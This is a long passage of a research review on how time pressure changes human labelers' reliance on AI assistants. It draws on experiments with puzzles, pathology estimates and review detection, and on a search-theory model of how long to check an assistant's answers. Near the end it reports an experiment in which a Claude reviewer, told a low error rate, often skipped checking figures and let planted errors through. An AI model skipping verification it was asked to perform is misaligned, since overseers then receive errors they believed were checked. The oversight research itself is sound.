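The accuracy cost may be avoidable. Kirchner and colleagues suggested using one model to find the answer and another to explain it, and Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver only for correctness, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier could check, without changing the answer. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. Kim and Lee's own version of the original game, using the same small model, reached 22.3%. The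 translations became shorter and more structured during training. Kim and Lee ran no human study, so it is still unknown whether a labeler with 45 seconds would judge the translations more accurately.

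## Does time pressure make labelers lean more on the assistant?

Time pressure tends to make people follow an assistant more closely if they see its advice before forming their own answer. In one experiment, people with on-screen timers gave the assistant's answer in 59% of the cases where it was wrong or second-best, compared with 41% for people without timers. If people have already answered, time pressure can have the opposite effect, because keeping an answer is quicker than reconsidering it. Relying more on the assistant is partly sensible, since people make more mistakes of their own when they hurry.

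### Why haste might favour a suggestion

One explanation is anchoring. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. People seem to start from that number, the anchor, and adjust until they reach a figure they find acceptable. Adjusting takes time and effort, and Swaroop and colleagues suggest that an AI recommendation acts as an anchor and that hurried people stop adjusting too soon.

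Suppose an assistant estimates that 60% of the cells in an image are tumor cells, and a pathologist with plenty of time would settle on 40%. If the pathologist starts from 60% and closes half of the remaining gap every 10 seconds, the estimate will be 50% after 10 seconds, 45% after 20 and 42.5% after 30. A pathologist who has to stop after 10 seconds ends up much closer to the assistant's estimate than one who has 30 seconds, even if both trust the assistant equally.

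The other explanation is that accepting the advice is the fastest way to finish. A labeler who has no answer yet can get one with a single click and use the time saved on other items. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. One participant wrote about the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

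Numerical estimates may make it possible to tell which explanation applies. An anchored labeler still examines the item and submits a figure between the assistant's and the one they would have given alone, while a labeler who just wants to finish submits the assistant's figure unchanged. When labelers choose from a list, both kinds submit the assistant's label, so their answers don't distinguish the explanations.

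Both explanations also imply that the effect of time pressure depends on whether labelers answer before they see the assistant's suggestion. If they do, their own answer becomes the anchor and keeping it is the quickest way to finish, so time pressure should make them follow the assistant less.

### How much reliance is sensible?

A labeler can rely more on an assistant without relying on it too much. Suppose a hurried labeler working alone gets 60% of yes-or-no items right, and the assistant gets 80% right. If the labeler copies every suggestion, accuracy rises by 20 percentage points. But the labeler also copies every wrong suggestion, so a measure that counts only the cases with wrong advice would show the maximum possible overreliance.

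For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice, which Harvey and Fischer introduced in 1997:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, sees the assistant's 60% and settles on 52%, the weight is 12/20, or 0.6. Ignoring the advice gives 0, and adopting it completely gives 1. Moving away from the advice, say to 35%, gives a negative weight (−0.25). The weight is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, because the formula then divides by zero.

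The best weight depends on how accurate the two estimates are. If their errors are independent and neither tends to be too high or too low, the most accurate average gives the advice a weight of

h² / (h² + a²),

where h is the typical size of the labeler's errors and a is the typical size of the assistant's (strictly, their standard deviations). When the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If haste makes the labeler's errors 40% larger, it rises to 0.66. A hurried labeler who still gave the advice a weight of 0.5 would be relying on it too little.

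People generally give advice less weight than that. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average. Time pressure could therefore bring some labelers closer to the best weight. It does harm when it leads them to follow bad advice as readily as good advice, or to give up an accurate answer they already had.

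### Logic puzzles with and without timers

Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles about sick aliens had definite answers, so the researchers could control how often the assistant was wrong. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and a set of rules. Some rules led from observed symptoms to an intermediate one, such as low blood pressure, which the participant needed to reach a medicine. The best medicine, which accounted for the most symptoms, scored 1, another valid medicine scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0.

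The assistant recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so its average score was 0.70. It also named the intermediate symptom behind its recommendation, which participants could check quickly.

One group got no advice, a second saw advice alongside the puzzle, and a third had to answer before seeing the advice and could then change their answer. A fourth group got one of these arrangements at random for each puzzle. In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternating between shifts with and without timers. In the second, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or with none. The 60-second timer on each puzzle was only a guide, and people who had to answer before seeing the advice got a new 20-second countdown when it appeared.

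The table gives the averages without timers, then with them. Overreliance is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that participants followed.

| Experiment and advice | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: none | 0.58 → 0.59 | 63 → 41 | – |
| First: shown with the puzzle | 0.74 → 0.72 | 48 → 39 | 51% → 56% |
| First: shown after an answer | 0.75 → 0.75 | 65 → 56 | 37% → 42% |
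| First: random mixture | 0.70 → 0.65 | 61 → 44 | 59% → 65% |
| Second: none | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Second: shown with the puzzle | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Second: shown after an answer | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| Second: random mixture | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

In the second experiment, people who saw the advice with the puzzle followed bad recommendations significantly more often when they had timers. They also worked almost twice as fast, and their average score fell by 0.03, compared with 0.15 for people without advice. The assistant therefore raised average scores by 0.11 points per puzzle without timers and by 0.23 with them.

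These results are compatible because only 40% of the recommendations were wrong or second-best. An 18-percentage-point rise in overreliance on those puzzles affects about seven puzzles in every 100, and on some of them the participant would have made a mistake anyway. At the average speeds and scores in the table, a participant hurrying for 20 minutes would earn about 22 points with advice shown first, 17 with advice shown after an answer and 14 with no advice. Copying more was a good strategy if a wrong prescription had no consequence beyond the lost point, but in most labeling work an undetected error does more harm than that.

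The overreliance figures also include answers that people would have given without advice. Half of the recommendations counted in those figures were for valid medicines, and a hurried person might stop at the first valid medicine anyway. Swaroop and colleagues don't report how often the unassisted group chose those medicines, so part of the rise from 41% to 59% could reflect lower standards instead of greater trust.

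### Habits that outlast the timer

In the first experiment, among people who saw the advice with the puzzle, overreliance rose by only five points under time pressure, a difference that chance could explain. The rise was probably small because many of them still hurried when the timers were off. They took 48 seconds per puzzle in shifts without timers, compared with 76 seconds for people in the second experiment who never saw a timer.

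Participants who started without timers worked faster in their later untimed shift, after completing a timed one. Swaroop and colleagues think people learned a fast way of working and kept using it, even when it made them less accurate. Practice must explain some of the extra speed, since people generally get faster at a new kind of puzzle. But a timed first shift predicted who would overrely on the assistant later and an untimed one didn't, which suggests that the timers changed how people used the advice.

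If the habit carries over in the same way on a labeling platform, a rushed batch could affect the quality of the next, unhurried one. How long the habit would last is unknown, because participants worked for only 20 minutes. Giving the same people timed and untimed items may also lead researchers to underestimate the effect of time pressure, so the second experiment used separate groups.

The random-mixture group, who saw advice with only some of the puzzles, doesn't fit the general pattern. Their overreliance fell from 50% to 44% with timers in the second experiment. Without timers, they copied advice more than people who saw it with every puzzle, which earlier researchers had also found and called a scarcity effect. An employer who hides suggestions on some items to keep labelers alert might therefore make them rely more on the suggestions that remain. With timers, the difference between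 the two groups disappeared.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

Professionals also seem to rely more on an assistant when they hurry, but the change is small. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. These images blurred three quarters of the way through the countdown, but participants could still submit an estimate after it ended.

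*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) almost certainly describes the same experiment. The number of participants, their ages and years of experience, the images and the countdown all match. One paper reports that average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown, and the other reports a rise from 0.49 to 0.55. Because the experiment appears to be the same, these figures count as one finding.

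The scores come from a variant of the weight of advice that runs from 0 to 1 and ignores direction. It divides the change in a person's estimate by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the advice. Someone who goes from 40% to 30% when the assistant's estimate is 60% has moved away from the advice but still scores 0.25. Two weeks passed between the estimates, so pathologists would have changed some of them without any advice, and the measure counts those changes as reliance. Hurried estimates probably vary more, so random variation may account for part of the increase.

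A second analysis accounted for direction by treating each final estimate as a weighted average of the pathologist's first estimate and the assistant's. The assistant's weight rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, while the weight of the first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This is evidence that reliance increased, but it is not conclusive, because a hurried first estimate may record the pathologist's opinion less precisely. The analysis would then give that estimate less weight even if the pathologist's view of the assistant had not changed.

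Relying more on the assistant under time pressure could also be sensible. Working alone, the pathologists missed the true percentage by an average of 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. If the assistant was about as accurate as an unhurried pathologist and made independent errors, the formula for the best weight gives roughly 0.50 without the countdown and 0.56 with it, the same increase that Rosbach and colleagues observed. The assistant may have been more or less accurate than this on these images, but a rise of 0.06 isn't necessarily a sign of bias.

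When the pathologists had the assistant, their average error fell to 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. The countdown therefore raised their average error by about half a point with the assistant and by 1.7 points without it, although the difference between those two increases could be due to chance.

The assistant can do harm in individual cases that don't show up in averages. Rosbach and colleagues counted the cases in which a pathologist's first estimate was on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of DNA test, but the final estimate was on the wrong side, as was the assistant's. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it, or about 7% each. In these cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With so few cases and such widely varying errors, the difference could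 easily be chance.

A reversal doesn't prove that the advice changed the pathologist's mind, either. Someone who estimates 24% one week and 27% two weeks later has crossed the threshold by changing their estimate three points. When pathologists used the assistant, 29 reversals went from the wrong side of the threshold to the right one, and 38 went the other way. The assistant reduced the average error but didn't improve decisions at that threshold.

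The 2024 paper focuses on cases where the pathologist's first estimate and the assistant's figure were wrong in the same direction. Pathologists stayed closer to the assistant's figure when it was close to their first estimate, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as confirmation bias, a preference for information that fits what one already believes. For each point between the first estimate and the assistant's figure, the final estimate was 0.65 points further from that figure without the countdown and 0.56 points further with it. They conclude that time pressure weakened the bias.

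A simpler explanation is that the fall from 0.65 to 0.56 may well be the same increase in reliance, measured in another way. Someone who always gives advice a weight w ends up at 1 − w of their original distance from it, so a rise in the weight of advice from 0.35 to 0.44 would produce this fall.

Professional experience affected reliance more than the countdown did. Each step up a four-level scale of experience lowered reliance by 0.06, so someone with over 15 years in the field would score about 0.18 lower than someone with under five. However, only two participants had under five years' experience, and most had over 15.

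### Other tasks where reliance rose

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, report the same tendency when people decide whether two faces belong to one person. They had passport control in mind, where officers may have a target of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger.

On longer jobs, time pressure can change how people use an assistant without much changing how often they use it. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave 40 freelance programmers either one hour or four to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. They used GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, to estimate how many steps each person would have needed without AI. The offloading score is the share of those steps that AI saved. Someone who took 12 steps instead of an estimated 20 would score 0.40.

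The average score was 0.45 for programmers with one hour and 0.31 for those with four. Programmers with one hour reused the tool's output directly in 26% of their interactions and rejected it in 16%. Those with four hours reused it directly in 12% and rejected it in 23%. The groups showed no statistically reliable difference on simpler measures, such as the share of code that came from AI or the number of interactions.

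This is weaker evidence about time pressure than it appears. Padmakumar and colleagues assumed from earlier research that people rely more on tools when they have less time, and they tested their measure by checking whether it showed this. If it hadn't, the measure would have looked faulty. The increase in direct reuse still suggests that hurried people save time by editing and questioning less. In labeling, the equivalent would be accepting a suggestion without changing it.

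### When hurried people rely less

The best-known contrary result comes from a study of airport-style luggage screening, which Rosbach and colleagues cite as a case where people relied less on automation when time was short. In that study, *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020), people inspected X-ray images alone, with a highly reliable automated aid or with a less reliable one, and in one condition they had 4.5 seconds per image.

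People with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone would have, so following it more closely would often have helped them. Rieger and Manzey conclude that an aid can reduce the harm from time pressure only if people make their own assessment before seeing its advice.

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, put participants under time pressure at two points. Participants examined an item and gave a first answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and made a final decision. They tended to keep their first answers, but they were more likely to follow the suggestion when they had longer for the final decision. When they had less time for the initial examination, the effect on reliance depended on the task.

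The timing of the assistant's advice explains much of the apparent conflict. Under time pressure, Swaroop and colleagues' participants, who saw the assistant's answer at the start, relied on it more, while Cao and colleagues' participants, who first answered on their own, relied on it less. In both studies, people in a hurry tended to keep the first answer they had. The pathologists belong with Swaroop and colleagues' participants because they saw the assistant's figure as soon as they saw the image and were unlikely to remember an estimate from two weeks earlier.

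When people answer before seeing the advice and the timer covers both steps, time pressure has two opposing effects. They have less time to work out a first answer, which gives them more reason to follow the advice, but they also have less time to reconsider once it appears. This may be why overreliance rose by only five and eight points in the groups that answered first in Swaroop and colleagues' experiments. The researchers didn't vary the two periods separately, so they couldn't tell how much each contributed.

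Less time at the start does little harm if a quick look is enough. In one face-matching experiment that Hua and colleagues cite, people were correct about 60% of the time after seeing the faces for 0.2 seconds, and almost 90% after two seconds or with no limit. Cutting their time from ten seconds to two would hardly have increased their need for advice, but cutting it to 0.2 seconds would have made advice valuable. This difference could explain some of the conflicting results.

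The luggage result fits less well, because hurried screeners apparently gained nothing from advice shown first, while hurried puzzle-solvers gained a great deal. The screeners may have needed less help. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, a similar experiment, people were right 88.3% of the time without an aid and 86.3% with one. The hurried puzzle-solvers scored 0.51 alone, far below their assistant's 0.70, so even careless copying could help them.

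In a task that lasts only a few seconds, people also have little attention to spare for an aid. In that second luggage experiment, accuracy fell from 90.4% under low time pressure to 83.7% under high pressure, mainly because people missed more target objects. Spending a second interpreting an aid uses a large part of a 4.5-second inspection but a negligible part of a 60-second puzzle. That could explain why some people ignore an aid when they are most rushed, though neither luggage experiment tested this directly.

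### Does answering first protect judgment?

A 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues examined cognitive forcing functions, design features that make people think before they accept advice. According to Swaroop and colleagues, people in that study overrelied on the AI less if they had to answer before seeing its recommendation. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. The study didn't put people under time pressure, which is when an extra step is hardest for labelers to fit in.

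Answering before seeing the advice still seemed to limit overreliance under time pressure. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, hurried people who answered first followed 44% of the bad recommendations, compared with 59% for those who saw the advice with the puzzle. But they took 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41, and their scores were almost the same (0.76 and 0.74). They may have resisted more good advice as well as more bad advice. Swaroop and colleagues cite research suggesting that experts can pay less attention to a recommendation after putting effort into their own answer.

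Haduong and Smith's experiment shows more directly how answering first can fail. Participants had to judge each hotel review before seeing the AI's verdict, which was wrong for half of the 24 reviews. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a short text written by ChatGPT. In the timed condition, a correct final answer earned a 50-cent bonus only if it came within 30 seconds, though late answers still counted.

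The researchers measured how often people who were initially wrong switched to the AI's correct verdict, and how often people who were initially right kept their answer when the AI was wrong. Among those who saw the written explanations, both rates fell significantly under the time limit. They made fewer useful switches and more harmful ones, so they were worse at telling good advice from bad. A single measure of how often they followed the AI could have missed this, because fewer useful switches lower the total while more harmful ones raise it.

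The main weakness was probably the first answer. People can detect fake reviews in this dataset only about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Someone who enters a guess to see the advice has little reason to defend it. ChatGPT could also write a plausible explanation for either verdict on the same review, so the explanation didn't help labelers judge whether the AI was right. Labelers would need a more informative first answer, or evidence they can check quickly, for the extra step to help much.

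Participants had 30 seconds for each timed review but used only 20 on average, compared with about 30 on the others. In another condition, they had no time limit and lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. They spent 40% longer on their first judgment and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed, as we would expect if they didn't know what to look for.

When time is very short, waiting for help may do more harm than good. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to read seven documents about a polluted water supply and write an essay on whether a city should accept the polluter's offer. They had either 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. The essay score was mainly a count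 of valid arguments, plus credit for citing and assessing sources, minus penalties for errors.

| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With ten minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who got it for the last three minutes and 20 seconds. Many in the late group said they couldn't use it effectively. With 30 minutes, people who started on their own scored higher, but no difference between pairs of groups was statistically significant. The overall reversal is better supported, because the effect of when people had the chatbot differed significantly between the two time limits.

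Starting alone had other benefits when there was enough time. With 30 minutes, people who got the chatbot late produced roughly as many valid arguments as those who never had it, but their arguments were less one-sided. People who had it throughout remembered less of the documents than people without it. Remembering less might matter to a labeler who has to explain a verdict or judge several outputs against the same source, even if the first verdict was correct.

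The experiment doesn't show whether starting alone protects people from wrong advice, because Zhi and colleagues found no case in their tests where the chatbot misrepresented a document. Essay writing also differs from labeling because any sound argument the chatbot supplies adds to the score, and the writer doesn't have to choose between conflicting answers. Help that arrives too late to read is probably worth very little in labeling too.

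It may be better to require a first answer only from some people and on some items. In an experiment with timers, Swaroop and colleagues divided the people who got a random mixture of arrangements into those who tended to overrely on the assistant and those who didn't. On hard puzzles, the overreliers scored 55% when they saw the advice immediately and 70% when they answered first. On easy puzzles, they scored about the same either way and finished sooner with immediate advice. People who didn't tend to overrely weren't clearly more accurate when they answered first, even on hard puzzles.

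These comparisons were exploratory and covered a few dozen people at most. Applying them would also require identifying overreliers early, for example by including items with known answers and deliberately wrong suggestions. Personality questionnaires did not reliably identify them, but behaviour did. In the second experiment, people who overrelied during the first ten minutes generally did so during the next ten, with or without timers.

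## How long is it worth checking an assistant's answer?

It is worth checking an assistant's answer until one more minute of checking would save less than a minute of trouble later. A model adapted from wartime submarine searches can be used to calculate how long that is. The rarer the assistant's errors, the shorter the best check, and below a certain error rate a labeler is better off accepting the answer without checking it. Copying a suggestion under time pressure can therefore be the right choice. But labelers who overestimate the assistant's reliability check too little, so they finish sooner but miss more errors.

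### From submarines to wrong labels

*Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986) traces the subject to a US Navy research group in which Bernard Koopman and his colleagues studied antisubmarine warfare. *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) derives Koopman's basic formula. Suppose a ship looks for a submarine by wandering at random across a region, and the strips of water it scans add up to x times the region's area. If its path is divided into N short pieces, each covers a share x/N of the region. The ship misses the submarine on any one piece with probability 1 − x/N, and on all of them with probability (1 − x/N)^N. As N grows, this approaches e^(−x). A ship that has scanned an area as large as the whole region (x = 1) still has a 37% chance of missing the submarine, because it has scanned some of the water more than once.

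Lijo applies the formula to a person looking for an error in an AI draft. If there is an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. With a κ of five minutes, a labeler finds 45% of errors within three minutes, 63% within five and 95% within fifteen.

People searching images follow a curve like this. Lee, Man and Chan (2019), in *Effects of magnification modes and location cues on visual inspection performance*, had 28 students look for one letter X among 1,500 other letters, viewing part of the image at a time. The times they took to find it closely fitted an exponential curve. The fitted line implies a start-up period of about 53 seconds and a κ of about three minutes. A labeler whose time limit is shorter than the start-up period would find nothing. But a false statement, unlike an X, may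 be hard to recognise even after the labeler has seen it.

### When checking stops being worthwhile

Suppose the assistant's answer is wrong with probability q. An error that the labeler finds takes R minutes to repair, and one that escapes takes c minutes to deal with later. If the labeler checks for V minutes, the expected total is

V + qR + q(c − R)e^(−V/κ).

One more minute of checking adds a minute to the first term and takes about q(c − R)e^(−V/κ)/κ off the last. The labeler should stop when that saving has fallen to one minute, which happens at

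V* = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R).

If q is below q†, even the first minute saves less than it costs, and the best checking time is zero.

If κ is five minutes, a repair takes ten minutes and an escaped error wastes ten hours (c = 600), the threshold q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The labeler should check for 12.3 minutes if the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, and for 0.8 minutes if it is wrong 1% of the time. At 10%, checking lowers the expected total from 60 minutes to about 18. At 1%, it saves only about four seconds.

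A labeler who stops at V* ends up with an escape rate of q†, whatever the assistant's error rate. In the example, cutting the assistant's error rate from 10% to 1% saves the labeler 11.5 minutes per item, but 0.85% of answers contain an escaped error either way. Lijo regards this as the model's surprising result.

A better assistant mainly saves time for labelers who set their own pace, and mainly improves accuracy for those under a tight time limit. A labeler who has to stop after three minutes misses 55% of the assistant's errors, regardless of how common they are. If the assistant's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, missed errors fall from 5.5% to 2.7% of items, and the labeler still takes three minutes.

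The right checking time also depends on who bears the loss from an error. In *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), a worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how hard to check the result. Because the worker and the institution have different gains and losses, handing over the task can benefit the worker and harm the institution, even if the worker is perfectly rational. If a missed error costs a labeler the equivalent of only 30 minutes' pay, the labeler's own q† is 5/20, or 25%, so the labeler has no reason to check answers that are wrong 10% of the time. An employer who loses ten hours per error would want a 12-minute check of the same answers.

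People seem to respond to these factors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarizes five experiments from 2023 in which participants engaged more with an AI's output when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. In the model, a smaller κ and a larger c both lower the threshold for checking.

Before labelers stop checking, someone has to establish that the error rate is below q†. If an auditor checks k answers and finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/k (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 0.85% takes 352 error-free answers in a row, all from the same kind of task.

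### What a time limit does to the value of help

A critique that points to possible errors should shorten the search. Suppose the assistant is wrong 10% of the time and a critique cuts κ from five minutes to two. That is a bigger improvement than Saunders and colleagues found with eight critiques. The table shows the share of items with an escaped error under different time limits. In the last column, the labeler spends a minute reading the critique before starting to check.

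| Time limit | No critique | Critique, no reading time | Critique, one minute to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 8.2% | 6.1% | 10.0% |
| 3 minutes | 5.5% | 2.2% | 3.7% |
| 6 minutes | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 15 minutes | 0.5% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Without a reading cost, the gain in accuracy is 3.3 percentage points at three minutes and half a point at fifteen. It is largest at

V = ln(5/2) / (1/2 − 1/5) ≈ 3.1 minutes.

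The labeler has little time to use the critique if the limit is shorter, and would find most of the errors without the critique if the limit is longer.

When the time limit is long, the critique saves the labeler time. Getting escaped errors down to 1% of items takes 11.5 minutes without the critique and 4.6 minutes with it.

When labelers choose their own time, easier checking can also make them slower. At an error rate of 1%, the best check lasts 0.8 minutes without the critique and 2.2 minutes with it, because the critique makes a longer check worthwhile. Escaped errors fall from 0.85% to 0.34%.

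The time spent reading a critique can cancel its benefit. If the critique takes r minutes to read, it helps only when (V − r)/2 is greater than V/5, that is, when the limit V is longer than 5r/3. A one-minute critique therefore helps only if the limit is longer than 1 minute 40 seconds, and a two-minute critique only if it is longer than 3 minutes 20 seconds. With a three-minute limit, which is close to where a critique that took no time to read would help most, a two-minute critique would leave the labeler slightly worse off. The calculation assumes that people find no errors while they read, so it slightly understates the benefit of a critique that quotes the passage it criticises.

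Without a time limit, slower checks only add to the cost. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of error checks in the US food-assistance program, varied the time that reviewers spent on each AI flag from 2.5 to 10 minutes and assumed that true and false flags took equally long to check. Slower checks made the work more expensive but didn't change which errors reviewers could correct.

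### Why overtrust is faster and worse

Overtrust is the belief that an assistant makes fewer errors than it does. It is a cause of overreliance, which can be observed in a labeler's answers. If the true error rate is q but the labeler believes it is q/m, the formula for V* gives a checking time that is κ ln m minutes too short.

The cost of that mistake follows from the expected total. For a labeler with the right belief, the last term, q(c − R)e^(−V/κ), equals κ at the best stopping point. Stopping κ ln m minutes earlier multiplies that term by m. The labeler saves κ ln m minutes of checking but adds κ(m − 1) minutes of expected trouble, a net loss of

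κ(m − 1 − ln m).

The formula holds as long as the labeler still does some checking. Suppose the assistant is wrong 10% of the time but the labeler thinks it is wrong 1% of the time, so m is 10. The labeler then checks each item for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and the escape rate is 8.5% instead of 0.85%. This saves 11.5 minutes of checking per item but adds an expected 45 minutes of trouble from escaped errors, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

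Too much suspicion does less harm than too much trust. A labeler who thinks the assistant is wrong ten times as often as it is loses about seven minutes per item to unnecessary checking. Small misjudgments matter little. When the labeler's estimate is off by a factor of two, the loss is 1.5 minutes for overtrust and 1.0 for distrust. Labelers therefore need to know the assistant's error rate only to within a factor of two or three.

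A tight time limit can hide moderate overtrust. With three minutes per item, a labeler who knows that the assistant's error rate is 10% will use all the time available. So will one who believes the rate is 2%, because they would want to check for 4.3 minutes. Their escape rates will differ only when the employer relaxes the limit.

Evidence from radiology suggests that beliefs about error rates change how long people look. Fanshawe (2015), in *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, reanalysed two studies in which 22 experienced readers examined 30 chest X-rays. Half of the images were abnormal, but the experimenters told readers to expect 30%, 50% or 73% to be abnormal. Raising the expected rate from 30% to 73% roughly doubled the average time readers spent on the same normal images, from 8.5–10.3 seconds to 17.1–18.3 seconds. Fanshawe estimates that readers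 covered around half of the possible locations when they expected 30% and nearly all of them when they expected 73%.

Lijo tested overtrust on AI reviewers rather than people. A Claude Sonnet 5.5 model reviewed short financial briefs with nine figures, three for each of three companies. Each brief contained either no errors or one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter or with two digits swapped. The reviewer could look up the true figures one at a time. It was told that each lookup took three minutes and that each missed error would lose ten hours. Checking all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

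In the main comparison, 30% of the briefs contained an error. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked something in all 40 reviews and no errors got through. When they gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Based on the time values in the instructions, trusting the assistant too much saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes later.

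The reviewer missed errors only because it didn't check. It corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the error. A warning to treat the 3% figure as unverified barely helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer called the figure unverified but checked nothing. Errors remained in 17.5% of briefs.

One result doesn't fit the model. When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it should have checked gradually more figures as errors became more common, but 96% of the time it looked up either none or all nine. A partial check would sometimes have been better, because a single lookup caught about a third of the errors. The experiment isn't direct evidence about people, because it tested one AI model whose instructions stated the prices, which a labeler has to guess.

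### Dividing ten minutes among three items

Labelers often have a total time budget instead of a limit on each item, and dividing it equally is rarely best. Koopman's *The Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1953) treats the general problem of dividing limited effort between two tasks. In searching, the rule is to put each minute where it has the best chance of finding something, which *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) describes as spending effort wherever the current rate of return is highest.

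For an item with error rate q that the labeler has already checked for V minutes, the return on another minute is about (q/κ)e^(−V/κ). Suppose the labeler has ten minutes for three items with error rates of 40%, 10% and 2%, and κ is five minutes for each. The first item offers the best return until the labeler has spent 5 ln 4 ≈ 6.9 minutes on it. At that point the first two items offer the same return, so the labeler splits the remaining 3.1 minutes evenly between them.

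The labeler therefore spends 8.5, 1.5 and 0 minutes on the three items and catches an expected 0.35 errors. With 3.3 minutes on each item, the labeler would catch an expected 0.25. The third item should get no time until the budget exceeds 23 minutes, because until then the labeler would catch more errors by spending another minute on either of the other two. Engler derives the same kind of threshold for regions of the sea that are too unlikely to contain the target.

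Dividing the time unequally matters much more than finding the exact split. A labeler who spent all ten minutes on the riskiest item would catch 0.346 errors, slightly fewer than the optimum of 0.353.

But the riskiest item isn't always the best one to check. If errors in the 40% item took an average of 50 minutes to find, a reviewer would catch 0.008 errors on average in the first minute, compared with 0.02 for the 10% item. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) makes a similar argument about reviewing language models' answers. Its ranking accounts for how likely an answer is to be wrong, how much harm the error would do, whether a reviewer could fix it and what the review would cost.

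The gains from dividing effort unequally vary. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, developed a method that learns which tasks most need human labels and assigns more labels to them. It matched the accuracy of an equal division with up to 22.7% fewer human labels in one comparison and up to 4.5% fewer in another. Their goal was to estimate quantities accurately, not to catch individual errors, so these figures are only a rough guide for checking an assistant's answers.

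### More time where the AI is less sure

In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues tested unequal time limits. Participants predicted whether students would pass a class, using facts such as absences and past failures along with an AI prediction. The researchers greatly overstated the AI's accuracy, telling participants it was 85%.

In the first experiment, 47 people had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and couldn't move on early. For eight of the 36 students, the researchers had replaced a correct AI prediction with its opposite. Participants rejected these false predictions 48% of the time with 10 seconds and 67% of the time with 25. If rejection followed Koopman's curve and was 48% at 10 seconds, κ would be about 15 seconds and the rejection rate at 25 seconds would be 80%. The actual rise was smaller, perhaps because some of the false predictions were convincing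 however long people looked.

The researchers then worked out how to divide a fixed amount of time between items. They assumed that when the AI has low confidence, extra time raises accuracy or at least doesn't lower it. When the AI has high confidence, they assumed that extra time doesn't help and may lower accuracy, because people may talk themselves out of a correct answer. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to give high-confidence items the minimum time and low-confidence items the rest. Koopman's rule also gives more time to low-confidence items, but for a different reason. In the checking model, extra time never does harm, but it helps less where errors are rare.

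In the second experiment, 479 people each judged 40 students, and the AI had low confidence in its predictions for half of those students. One group had 25 seconds for low-confidence predictions and 10 for high-confidence ones. A second group had the same limits and also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high. A third had about 18 seconds for every student, and a fourth had either 10 or 25 seconds, assigned at random. A fifth worked without the AI and had 25 seconds per student.

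The unequal limits made no detectable difference to overall accuracy, which was between 61.0% and 61.9% in all five groups. But when the AI's prediction was wrong and its confidence was low, people who saw the confidence level were right 43.8% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who had the same limits without being told why, and about 36% for the other two groups with AI help. People without the AI were right 61.8% of the time.

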